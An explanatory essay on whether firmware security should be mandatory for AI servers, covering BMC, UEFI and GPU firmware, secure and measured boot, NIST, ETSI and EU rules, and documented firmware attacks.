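# Should Firmware and GPU Firmware Security Be Mandatory for AI Infrastructure?

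## Firmware in an AI server and how it is protected

Firmware is code stored in a hardware component that starts and runs that component, beneath the operating system. It stays in memory when the power is off, and almost every electronic device has some, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An AI server, which trains or runs AI models on graphics processors (GPUs), contains a lot of it. Anyone who can alter this code can operate below the operating system and most of the security tools that run on it. In a NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) count threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that AI data centres face. These threats are the reason for proposals to make firmware protection compulsory for organisations that run AI servers.

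### From power-on to a running job

NVIDIA's DGX B300, which has eight GPUs, is an example of a current AI server. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* shows many of its parts on two trays. The motherboard tray holds the central processors (CPUs) and a management controller, and the GPU tray holds the GPUs and the NVSwitch chips that connect them. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 kinds of firmware for the August 2026 release, each with its own version number. The server may have even more programmable chips than that. Regenscheid (2017) wrote in the public draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* that a system may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers, which are small single-chip computers.

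The start-up order differs between designs, but is roughly as follows. Once power is connected, parts of the server run code even though it is nominally off. The power supplies have their own microcontrollers. Programmable logic chips (CPLDs) switch on the supply voltages in sequence. Small security chips, which NVIDIA calls external roots of trust (ERoTs), check the firmware of the larger components before those components run it.

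The baseboard management controller, or BMC, starts early too. It is a small separate computer on the server board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the main operating system isn't working. According to the slides of a 2026 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, *DEFCON34 LightsOut*, it controls power, keyboard and screen, firmware updates, and a virtual USB drive from which the server can boot. It also collects temperature and power readings. In an AI data centre, it is usually on a separate management network.

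An administrator, or a script working through the BMC, then turns on the main processors (CPUs), which run the UEFI firmware. UEFI is the successor to the BIOS, and NVIDIA still labels it SBIOS. It initialises the memory, finds the devices on the server's internal data link (PCIe) and loads the operating system. A network card or GPU may also carry an "expansion ROM", which is firmware that the CPU runs during start-up, as Regenscheid points out. Some UEFI code stays in memory after the operating system has started and runs in a protected processor mode.

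Each GPU on the GPU tray has its own firmware, which runs on small control processors inside the chip. The tray also has a management controller, the HMC, which discovers the devices around it and supplies readings about them. According to Lenovo's *compute tray firmware* instructions, an HMC update on one compute tray automatically includes new firmware for the processor and the GPU.

The network cards and drives also run firmware. The B300 has ConnectX-8 adapters on the GPU tray, a BlueField-3 card with its own processors, and an ordinary Intel network card. Each solid-state drive contains a controller whose firmware places data in the flash memory and finds it again. Once the operating system has loaded the GPU driver (ordinary software, not firmware), a scheduler can start a job. Training data then moves from the drives or the network across PCIe switches to the GPUs, and each device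 along the way runs firmware.

Component makers usually write the firmware for their own parts, and the server maker gathers it into packages. For the B300, NVIDIA names parts from Broadcom, Intel, Delta, Micron and SK hynix, so an operator of this one server probably runs code from at least six companies. For the older DGX H100 and H200, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* also lists Astera Labs, Samsung, Kioxia and LiteOn. BMC firmware varies more in origin. HPE and Dell sell their own versions, called iLO and iDRAC, while NVIDIA has said that BMCs often use third-party firmware.

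The table sets the main components beside the harm that altered firmware could do, drawing on Guo and Tomlinson and on Regenscheid's draft.

| Component | What altered firmware could do | Usual author |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Change boot settings, install other firmware, cut the power | Server maker, often on third-party code |
| UEFI | Run with the highest privilege on the motherboard and survive a disk replacement | Server maker, often on licensed code |
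| GPU | Serve as a base for attacks on the rest of the system | GPU maker |
| GPU board's controller (HMC) | Interfere with the management of the GPU tray | GPU maker |
| Network card | Copy data out, or intercept and alter traffic | Card maker |
| Drive and its controller | Compromise stored data, or attack other parts | Drive or controller maker |
| CPLDs and similar logic chips | Leave the server unable to start | Server or board maker |

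Updates reach these parts through the BMC's network interface or from the server's own operating system. NVIDIA estimates that the August 2026 release takes about 1 hour 49 minutes to install on the motherboard tray if the components update one after another, or 35 minutes if they update in parallel, plus 11 minutes for the GPU tray. These times exclude restarts. New firmware for the ERoTs and CPLDs takes effect only after someone cuts and restores mains power to the whole machine.

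### Fingerprints, signatures and the root of trust

Most firmware protections rely on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two texts differ by only one bit. Changing one bit of a firmware image of many megabytes also produces a fingerprint that looks unrelated to the original, and there is no known practical way to make a second image with the same fingerprint.

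A digital signature ties the fingerprint to the firmware's maker. The maker hashes a new image and signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. The device stores the matching public key, or a hash of that key, where ordinary software cannot change it. When an update arrives, the device hashes the image again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. If anyone has altered a byte, the check fails and the device keeps its old firmware. Regenscheid's draft specifies signatures with a security strength of at least 112 bits, meaning the best known attack should take at least about 2^112 operations.

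A valid signature shows who released an image and that it arrived intact, but the code may still contain bugs. The signature also does not show that the server's owner wanted the update. The draft treats permission to install as a separate matter, normally for the owner to decide. The scheme also depends on the maker keeping its private key secret, because a thief could use it to sign malware that the maker's devices would accept. Makers therefore need a way to replace keys, but a key store they can update is also easier for an attacker to tamper with.

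The checking of code starts with the root of trust, a hardware component that is trusted by design because nothing beneath it can check it. If it works incorrectly, no other part will detect the fault. Makers therefore either fix its code permanently in read-only memory or allow only verified changes to it. Read-only code is very hard to attack, but the maker cannot repair a flaw found after the sale.

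A server may need several roots of trust, since its parts come from different makers and start independently. The B300 has one external root of trust (ERoT) for the BMC, one for the UEFI firmware and at least one more on the GPU tray. According to NVIDIA's attestation documentation, each ERoT is paired with a particular type of component and reports on its own firmware as well as the component's. The GPU may go through two checks, one by the external chip and another by code inside the GPU, according to a reply on NVIDIA's forum to a user's question about the root of trust built into the GPU.

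### Secure boot, measured boot and rollback protection

An attacker who can write to the memory chip without going through the update process can avoid the signature check on updates, so secure boot repeats the check at start-up. The root of trust checks the UEFI firmware, the UEFI firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the operating system's core. Each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid, so an altered stage does not run, provided that every earlier check was sound.

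"UEFI Secure Boot" refers more narrowly to the step at which the UEFI firmware decides what other code to start. A hierarchy of keys determines whose signatures it accepts. A platform key, normally the server maker's, authorises "key exchange keys", whose holders can change the lists of permitted and forbidden software. In its July 2026 update for the DGX H100 and H200, NVIDIA added a 2023 Microsoft key exchange key, signed with its own platform key. NVIDIA and Microsoft therefore both have some control over what may boot on these servers, unless the owner installs different keys.

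Measured boot keeps a record and blocks nothing. Each stage takes the fingerprint of the next stage before running it and sends that fingerprint to a protected chip, commonly a trusted platform module (TPM). The chip does not simply store the fingerprint. It combines it with what its register already holds:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the new fingerprint, $R_{\text{old}}$ is the register's current value, the double bar joins the two end to end, and $H$ is the hash function. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so malware that loads late in the start-up cannot erase the entries made before it. Changing a single byte in any stage, or the order of the stages, changes the final value.

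NVIDIA's InfiniBand network switches use this method. The NVIDIA manual assigns register 0 to the UEFI firmware, register 4 to the boot loader and the operating system's core, and register 7 to the secure boot policy, including its certificates, so an investigator who finds an unexpected value has some idea where to look. The weak spot is the first step, where the UEFI firmware records its own fingerprint. A tampered version could record the fingerprint of a clean one, unless something beneath it had checked it first. Attestation, a signed report by the device of which firmware and settings it is running, is meant to get the record to someone outside the machine in a form they can trust.

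Neither secure boot nor measured boot fully protects against old firmware. Suppose a maker discovers a serious flaw in version 5 and releases version 6. Version 5 still carries a genuine signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. With rollback protection, the device either refuses to install anything below a set minimum version or requires something extra, such as a person physically present at the machine. Administrators sometimes have good reason to go back, however, because a new version doesn't work properly. Regenscheid's draft allows for this, but recommends that devices prevent unauthorised returns to a version with a known weakness.

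### The three aims of NIST SP 800-193

In May 2018, NIST brought these techniques together in the final version of Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018). Its three aims are to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from attacks quickly and securely. Earlier NIST guidance concentrated on protecting the BIOS, while this publication covers the whole platform, including both firmware code and the settings it depends on.

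Protection means accepting only signed updates and locking the memory chips so that the firmware cannot be changed any other way. Detection means checking the code before it runs, using information that an attacker cannot corrupt even after corrupting the firmware. Some components are too simple to do this themselves, so the 2017 draft allows a component without a root of trust to rely on another component that has one. For logic chips that cannot do cryptographic checks, the draft accepts hardware that detects when the chip has failed to load, which would catch accidental damage more reliably than careful tampering.

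Recovery requires a good copy of the firmware and a trustworthy way to restore it. NVIDIA's ERoTs use a common arrangement, with two slots for each piece of firmware. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, an update overwrites the inactive slot, the server boots from it, and a background process then copies the new version into the other slot. The spare copy helps if one slot becomes corrupted, but not if the new version is flawed, since both slots contain it after a few minutes. Regenscheid's draft notes that a system that always restores the same vulnerable version may be attacked and recovered repeatedly. Restoring firmware can also destroy evidence of what the attacker did, so the draft suggests keeping the attacked image where practical.

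The draft sets criteria for whole platforms as well as components. A platform counts as resilient only if every device it needs to boot and work meets the guidelines for all three aims. Most of the work falls to manufacturers, who are the document's main audience. An operator can choose equipment with these features, configure it and keep it up to date, but cannot add a root of trust to a board that lacks one. Some server makers advertise conformity. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions*, for example, describes the company's root of trust as an implementation of SP 800-193, with secure boot, secure updates, automatic recovery and rollback prevention.

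### Controls, baselines and overlays

Security rules tend to use NIST's terms for such measures. A control is a security measure that a standard or rule specifies for an organisation, such as verifying the signature on a firmware update. A baseline is the set of controls that a standard assigns to systems of a given impact level. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay is a published adjustment of a baseline for one kind of system, and it may be stricter or less strict than the baseline, according to NIST's glossary entry *overlay*.

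## What "mandatory" would mean, and what existing rules already require

Outside the US federal government, NIST's controls bind an organisation only if a law or a contract refers to them. A proposal to make firmware security mandatory must therefore specify whom the rule binds, which measures it requires, who checks them, and what happens when an organisation doesn't comply.

Deciding who a mandate should bind is difficult because no single party controls the firmware. A maker designs the hardware and signs the updates. An operator runs the physical servers and decides when to install the updates. A tenant, a customer whose work runs on an operator's servers, can usually neither sign nor install them. A universal requirement would apply the same firmware measures to every organisation running AI systems, including both a start-up that rents eight GPUs by the hour and the cloud company that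 owns them. The start-up could comply only through an inherited control, which a customer counts as met because its provider carries it out.

A rule requiring "secure firmware" could mean buying servers that have secure boot, installing security updates within 30 days, or collecting an attestation report whenever a server starts. The rule would also have to name the components it covers, since one that covered only the BMC and the UEFI firmware would leave out the GPUs.

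The cheapest way to check compliance is to accept the organisation's own declaration. An auditor can compare update records with a sample of servers. A laboratory can test a product before it goes on sale, but a buyer learns little from the result about how an operator will run the product two years later. Attestation could in principle let an outsider check every server each time it starts. Two rules with the same wording may have very different effects if one relies on a signed form and the other on evidence from the machine.

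What follows from failure depends mostly on the legal form of the rule.

| Form of rule | Whom it binds | Who usually checks | What may follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Only those who choose to adopt it | The organisation itself | Nothing directly |
| Contract or procurement term | The company that signs, and often its suppliers | The customer or an outside assessor | Loss of the contract, damages |
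| Product law | Makers, importers and sellers | The maker, or an independent body for riskier products | Fines, removal from sale |
| Statute on operators | Organisations in the sectors and size classes that the law names | A regulator | Fines, binding orders |

Most texts that deal specifically with AI servers are voluntary guidance. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for the US government to make this designation, with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools. It would not itself require any firmware measure, though a later law could use the designation to define which companies that law covers.

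### What NIST's guidance asks for

NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, warns strongly about firmware but offers few measures to protect it. The only measure it links to firmware attacks is a hardware root of trust, which it describes as effective against attacks on UEFI firmware. Its chapter on solutions sets no deadline for firmware updates, asks for no inventory of firmware versions and gives no criteria for BMCs. The draft briefly mentions GPU firmware as one of several parts of an accelerator that attackers might target, but neither of the two examples that follow depends on altered firmware. They are data left in GPU memory after a job and Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

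The draft presents its list of measures as an incomplete foundation for later guidelines, and states that established standards specifically for AI data centre security are lacking. Its firmware advice currently gives operators little to follow beyond buying servers with a root of trust. The draft is voluntary outside government, so private companies may ignore even that.

Comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft of SP 800-239 closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a later version by early December. For an earlier NIST publication, SP 800-234, comments closed on 4 August 2025 and the final version came out nine months later, on 4 May 2026, according to the page of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. At the same pace, the final SP 800-239 would come out in late June 2027. It would still be a threat analysis, and guidelines with specific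 controls would presumably take longer.

SP 800-234 is an overlay of specific security controls for high-performance computing, the large scientific machines that AI data centres resemble. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) wrote it for security managers, compliance officers and system administrators, among others. It starts from NIST's moderate baseline and adjusts 60 controls. The previous year's public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), has 288 controls, made up of 287 from the baseline and an added limit on simultaneous sessions.

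That draft covers firmware under control SI-7, which requires organisations to check their software, firmware and information for unauthorised changes. The draft narrows the control to the system's own software and firmware, excluding programs that users install for themselves. An operator who adopts the overlay must therefore check firmware integrity, but the overlay contains no advice on how to do so for a GPU or a BMC.

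Other adjustments in the draft affect firmware indirectly. Guo and colleagues accept that repairs may have to wait for vendors' schedules, and that long computing jobs may outlast an organisation's normal deadline for installing patches. This is a sensible concession for a machine in the middle of a month-long training run, but it may leave a known firmware flaw unpatched for that month. They also suggest that scanning one of many identical servers may be enough. That works for known vulnerabilities, which servers with the same firmware version share, but it would not reveal firmware that an attacker had altered on a single machine.

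Two further NIST projects deal with AI more broadly. One, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of security outcomes, to AI. It covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST called the text a preliminary draft, meant to show where its technical content was heading. It took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to publish an initial public draft afterwards, according to Farmer and Abutouq in *Cyber AI Profiles*.

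The other project, a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), adjusts controls from NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note republished on Mondaq, lists planned use cases that include adapting and using generative AI, fine-tuning predictive AI, and using AI agents. These categories depend on what an organisation does with a model. For firmware, it is more useful to group organisations by whether they control the hardware. A company that uses an agent through a website and one that runs the same agent on its own servers could both fall under the agent overlay, but only the second can update a BMC.

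### Why common standards fit AI training poorly

Like NIST, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds a gap. It examines widely used standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the audit scheme SOC 2. Its main finding is that these standards were not designed for AI training, though it regards many of their controls as still applicable.

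A conventional data centre can inspect much of the traffic that crosses its boundary. During training, far more data moves between the servers inside, too fast for inspection to be practical. A single compromise could also spread across a cluster through the "management plane", which includes BMCs and the software that manages firmware. The firmware of accelerators, network cards and switches adds to the code that the owner has to trust. Since only a few companies sell this hardware, buyers have less power to demand better firmware.

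The think tank recommends writing an overlay for AI training clusters that starts from NIST's high-impact controls, a stricter baseline than the moderate one in SP 800-234. For now, it wants operators to isolate management networks, restrict access to BMCs, vet firmware suppliers, and define update practices that suit the sensitivity of the environment. These recommendations are more concrete than those in SP 800-239, though the last one doesn't set a deadline for updates.

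However, the analysis covers only data centres with one owner and one tenant, built to train frontier models, where the likely attackers include states. It supports special rules for such sites, but gives much weaker support for applying the same rules to a hospital with one GPU server. The hospital has different data and faces different attackers, and ordinary standards may work reasonably well for it.

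### A European specification with a firm requirement

The European standards body ETSI goes further than NIST on secure boot. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) states that an AI computing platform "shall support and implement a secure boot mechanism". In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The specification is for people who design AI computing platforms, whether for data centres or for smaller sites near users. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a "systematic security baseline".

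Some related requirements would make firmware attacks harder. For example, designers must disable external debugging ports after manufacture, because an attacker with physical access could use them to read or change low-level code. The platform must block remote logins to accounts with full administrator rights and be able to back up and restore its configuration. A safe mode that returns an attacked platform to a known normal state is recommended but not required.

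Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible committee, called the requirements "concrete and actionable" in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The requirements on firmware are fairly brief. ETSI mentions remote attestation only as an example of what a secure boot solution might include. The separate root of trust and boot check for the AI accelerator appear in an annex marked "informative", so a designer can conform without following it. A strict reader could argue that the platform includes its GPUs, so their firmware needs secure boot too, but a designer could check only the main processor's start-up and still claim to conform. ETSI would have to clarify whether secure boot must cover GPUs before anyone could use the specification as a firmware rule for them.

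A "shall" in this ETSI specification also binds only those who claim to follow it. ETSI gives no assurance that the specification conforms to any law. But a buyer could require compliance with the specification in a contract, and a supplier who signed would then have to comply.

### How guidance turns into contract terms

NIST guidance has often become legally binding through federal procurement, as the law firm Wiley Rein describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). SP 800-53 began as NIST's catalogue of controls. Federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, then required contractors to implement it. SP 800-161, on supply chain security, has become compulsory in some procurements. The firm expects that a final SP 800-239 may follow the same path. Wiley Rein sells help with comments to NIST, so it has a commercial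 reason to stress the document's importance, but the earlier cases support its prediction.

The obligation can then pass down the supply chain. If a cloud company promises a federal agency that it checks the integrity of its firmware, it needs signed images and technical information from its server maker. It therefore writes a matching term into the purchase contract, and the server maker may do the same with its BMC code supplier. The cloud company may also find it simpler to use one process for all its servers, which would also benefit its private customers.

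The agency can now end the contract if the contractor fails to comply, and a contractor that knowingly makes false claims about its security may face a lawsuit under the US False Claims Act. But contract requirements don't cover a private company that trains models on its own servers and sells nothing to the government. They also work best for large buyers, because a small buyer has little power to make a leading GPU maker change its firmware.

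At a NIST workshop in January 2026, hardware specialists from industry, universities and government suggested procurement requirements as one possible economic incentive for stronger supply chain security. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) also lists attestation and "tiered assurance" among the participants' priorities. NIST has recorded these suggestions but has not made them requirements.

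The US Congress has already taken a step toward mandatory security requirements for AI used in defence. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The framework must build on existing standards, including NIST's, and address risks such as supply chain tampering and the theft of AI systems.

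Congress placed the immediate duty on the department. Companies that develop or host AI for it will have to comply once the framework's requirements reach the defence procurement rules and their contracts. The Act leaves the detailed measures to the framework. It does not specify whether a contractor must, for example, collect attestation reports from its BMCs, but such a measure could become compulsory through the framework without another statute.

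### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, has more legal force than any of these texts. It binds makers, importers and distributors, and applies directly in every member state. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network, including components sold separately. The Act defines software as computer code, which is broad enough to include firmware.

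On this wording, the Act covers GPUs, server boards and complete servers sold in the EU. It exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence, but has no general exemption for business equipment. It is less clear how strictly authorities will treat a GPU. Makers of most products may assess their own compliance, but the Act sets tougher procedures for "important" products, which include microprocessors with security-related functions. A modern data centre GPU has its own root of trust and encryption hardware. Whether that makes it an important product depends on what counts as its core function, which is presumably computation. Containing an important product does not by itself make a server one.

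The duties take effect in stages. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These reporting duties also cover products sold before that date, so they apply to the firmware of GPUs already in use.

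The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. The Act does not prescribe secure boot or a particular root of trust. A GPU maker could choose its own methods, but would find it hard to explain how it protected its firmware without checking signatures. Breaches of the essential requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also take a product off the market.

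This still leaves several gaps for AI infrastructure:

- An operator can leave the maker's update uninstalled without breaching the Act.
- A cloud company that builds servers purely for its own use probably does not place them on the market, so the Act may not cover them.
- Units sold before 11 December 2027 escape the design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. Many of the clusters that companies are building now will therefore run for years on hardware outside those requirements.

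A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires many cloud and data centre operators to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to handle vulnerabilities. These duties are broad enough to include firmware, but the directive leaves most of the choice of measures to national rules, further EU acts and the operators. Together, the two laws cover makers and operators, but neither sets a specific firmware standard for AI servers.

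### Intact firmware and control over chips

These rules all treat firmware security as protection for the people who own or use a server. Some export policy proposals would instead use firmware to restrict the owner, for instance by requiring a chip to report its location or stop working outside permitted countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips under export control.

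Both ideas rely on similar technology. In one common design for location checks, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures the time until the reply arrives. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes $t$ seconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}$$

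The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Slow networks can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The result is useless if the owner can alter the firmware and copy the key to a device elsewhere. Location checks therefore need intact firmware, but lawmakers could adopt a firmware integrity rule without requiring location checks.

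The 2025 dispute over NVIDIA's H20 shows how easily the two become entangled. NVIDIA designed the H20, a GPU, for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

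NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog in August that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He distinguished it from optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone. This distinction, which concerns consent, became more relevant in December 2025, when NVIDIA presented optional data-centre monitoring software that could help customers locate their GPUs.

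A firmware integrity rule could not have settled the H20 dispute. If NVIDIA had written a tracking function into the firmware and signed it, the code would have passed secure boot, matched the company's fingerprint, and counted as intact under NIST's firmware guidelines. To test the regulator's suspicion, independent experts would have had to examine the source code and confirm that it produced the exact image on the chip. They might also have had to examine the hardware, because a hidden function could be there instead of in the firmware.

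The regulator's worry is still relevant to a firmware mandate. Secure boot prevents an attacker from replacing the maker's code, but it also prevents an owner from removing a function the maker has signed. A foreign customer might reasonably fear that a government able to require locked firmware would later require additions to it. Legislators could reduce this fear by stating that the rule does not require location reporting or usage limits, and by letting the owner decide which updates to install. The customer would still have to trust the maker, which holds the signing key, and the government with authority over that maker.

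## Why attacks on server firmware are hard to see and hard to remove

Ordinary security rules already require organisations to patch software, control passwords and watch for intruders. Anyone who wants a separate control for firmware has to explain why those measures aren't enough. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Firmware has more privilege than the operating system.
2. Altered firmware survives when the owner reinstalls the operating system.
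3. Ordinary security tools cannot see it.
4. Attackers do use it.

If all four hold, an organisation could follow every ordinary rule, clean up after a break-in and still have the intruder in its servers. Most of the evidence concerns BMCs and UEFI firmware, which researchers have studied longer than GPU firmware.

### More privilege than the operating system

A BMC can access its server's memory. Schneier on Security's *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (2013) warned that the specification for IPMI, the protocol administrators usually use to reach a BMC, allows the BMC "full access to system memory and I/O space". HD Moore's *Lights Out* (2026) reports that HPE's iLO 4 controller can read and write a 16-megabyte window of the server's memory, and that the server's operating system cannot see this happen. In 2019 researchers used this access to recover the encryption keys of the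 NotPetya malware from a server it had locked.

Sixteen megabytes is far too little for a large AI model but more than enough for an encryption key, which takes up only a few dozen bytes. An intruder can also use the BMC to start the server from a virtual drive. On Dell servers, the BMC supplies code that the main processor runs before the operating system loads. Dell designed this feature intentionally, so an intruder who controlled the BMC could use it without exploiting another flaw.

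Control also runs from the main operating system to the BMC, because software with administrator rights on that system can often manage the BMC without a BMC password. Moore found that iLO 4 logs such software in automatically, and that OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system, grants it administrator rights. An attacker who breaks in through an ordinary program can therefore move from there into the BMC's firmware. In a "bare-metal" cloud, where each tenant rents a whole server, every tenant starts with administrator rights on the main operating system.

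### An 18-year-old flaw in shared boot code

Most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware from the same open-source code, EDK II. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a serious flaw in the part of EDK II that loads an operating system over the network, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). The flaw is a faulty calculation that dates from April 2008.

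Without a password, an attacker who can reach a server while it boots from the network can always crash the start-up, and can also run their own code if they know the exact firmware build. Google's firmware security team ran such code in a laboratory. The code disabled the firmware's signature checks, and the machine then started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still switched on. That machine would have satisfied a rule that only required operators to enable Secure Boot.

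Google's test shows how much power such an attacker would have, but servers that start from their own disks are not exposed to the attack. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, also points out that the attacker has only a few moments during start-up and must adapt the attack to the hardware. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known exploitation in the wild as of 2 December, although exploit code had reportedly appeared in three public repositories. These limits are less reassuring for data centres than for most offices, because companies routinely use network boot to install or reinstall servers in bulk.

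Firmware fixes reach servers slowly because each maker has to build them into the firmware of each server model. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, accepted a fix on 15 October. HPE had updates for several product lines by mid-November, while Supermicro offers fixes for many older boards only on request. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup reports that the company estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes in general.

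An operator can do little about this delay except turn off network boot or protect the network that provides it. The EDK II networking code had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and a rule for operators would not have changed that. The case supports duties on makers, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, more than it supports a patching deadline that an operator might be unable to meet.

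### Surviving a clean reinstall

Reinstalling an operating system writes only to the server's disks. The BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts in a separate memory chip, so replacing the disks doesn't remove them either. UEFI firmware has its own chip too.

A firmware update may not remove altered code, because the suspect controller often installs the update itself and then reports which version it is running. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that exploited this in HPE iLO 4 controllers by faking updates and staying in place. According to Moore, it had been present since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command.

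Altered firmware can also persist when a server passes from one customer to another. In 2019 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, changed a single bit of its BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the machine. When its researchers rented the same server again, they found that IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but left the altered firmware. IBM responded by rewriting BMC firmware before handing a server to the next customer. This control is fairly cheap, and an ordinary clean-up of the operating system is no substitute for it.

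A hardware root of trust should make persistence much harder because it checks the firmware from outside, but the check can itself contain flaws. In 2025 the security company Binarly bypassed an earlier patch for Supermicro BMCs and found a further vulnerability, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. A successful attacker could have kept permanent access. This was laboratory work, and Supermicro has released updates. The findings still suggest that a buyer should ask who has tried to defeat a product's firmware checks, as well as whether the maker says it conforms to NIST's guidelines.

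Old signed programs can also undermine a clean installation. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that Secure Boot still accepted several vulnerable boot programs, even on fully patched systems, because they had valid signatures and Microsoft's list of forbidden software did not yet include them. An attacker with enough access could reinstall one of these programs after the owner had installed a newer version. Rollback protection addresses this problem in firmware.

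The premise that firmware attacks persist therefore holds most clearly for older servers, because on newer ones an attacker must also get past the root of trust. Even if one does, owners can usually recover by rewriting the memory chip with separate equipment or replacing the board, though this is a large job for a cluster with thousands of servers.

### What security tools can and cannot see

Most security software for servers runs on the main operating system and cannot inspect the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer. According to a 2013 post on Schneier on Security, activity on the BMC is "essentially invisible" without a skilled hardware specialist or full access to the controller's own system.

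A scanner elsewhere on the network can often identify a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) and test it for known weaknesses. Moore has published a free tool that does this with 116 checks. Altered firmware that responds normally is much harder to find. To detect it, an operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect firmware reports, such as a check by a separate root of trust.

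Eclypsium and NVIDIA applied the visibility argument to AI models in a demonstration. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes how compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. If so, an operator could examine the model file, find nothing wrong and still serve unreliable answers.

How far the demonstration supports a firmware rule depends on which component the attacker has to alter and what access the attack assumes. An attacker who already has administrator rights on a server can replace the model file or change the program that runs it without altering the firmware. The demonstration supports a firmware rule only if the attack needed less access than that, or if it survived a clean-up that would have removed ordinary malware.

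The companies also have a commercial interest. Eclypsium sells a product that verifies firmware in AI data centres, and it joined an NVIDIA programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). Their demonstration shows that a model can be manipulated this way in a laboratory, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so to a customer's model.

### What attackers have done so far

Attackers can use firmware in two ways. They can exploit a flaw or weak password in a BMC to get into a server, or they can change the firmware so that they can stay there. The public record has far more cases of the first kind. The cases below all come from real attacks. The BMC cases draw mainly on Moore's history, and the security company ESET reported the two UEFI cases, LoJax and BlackLotus.

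| Case | Component | What attackers did | Did they change firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-12542, 2017–18 | HPE BMCs | Used a flaw to gain access | Not reported |
| JungleSec, 2018 | BMCs | Entered through the BMC and encrypted the server's data | Not reported |
| LoJax, 2018 | UEFI firmware on PCs | Installed spyware that survived a disk replacement | Yes |
| iLOBleed, 2021 | HPE BMCs | Stayed hidden and wiped disks | Yes |
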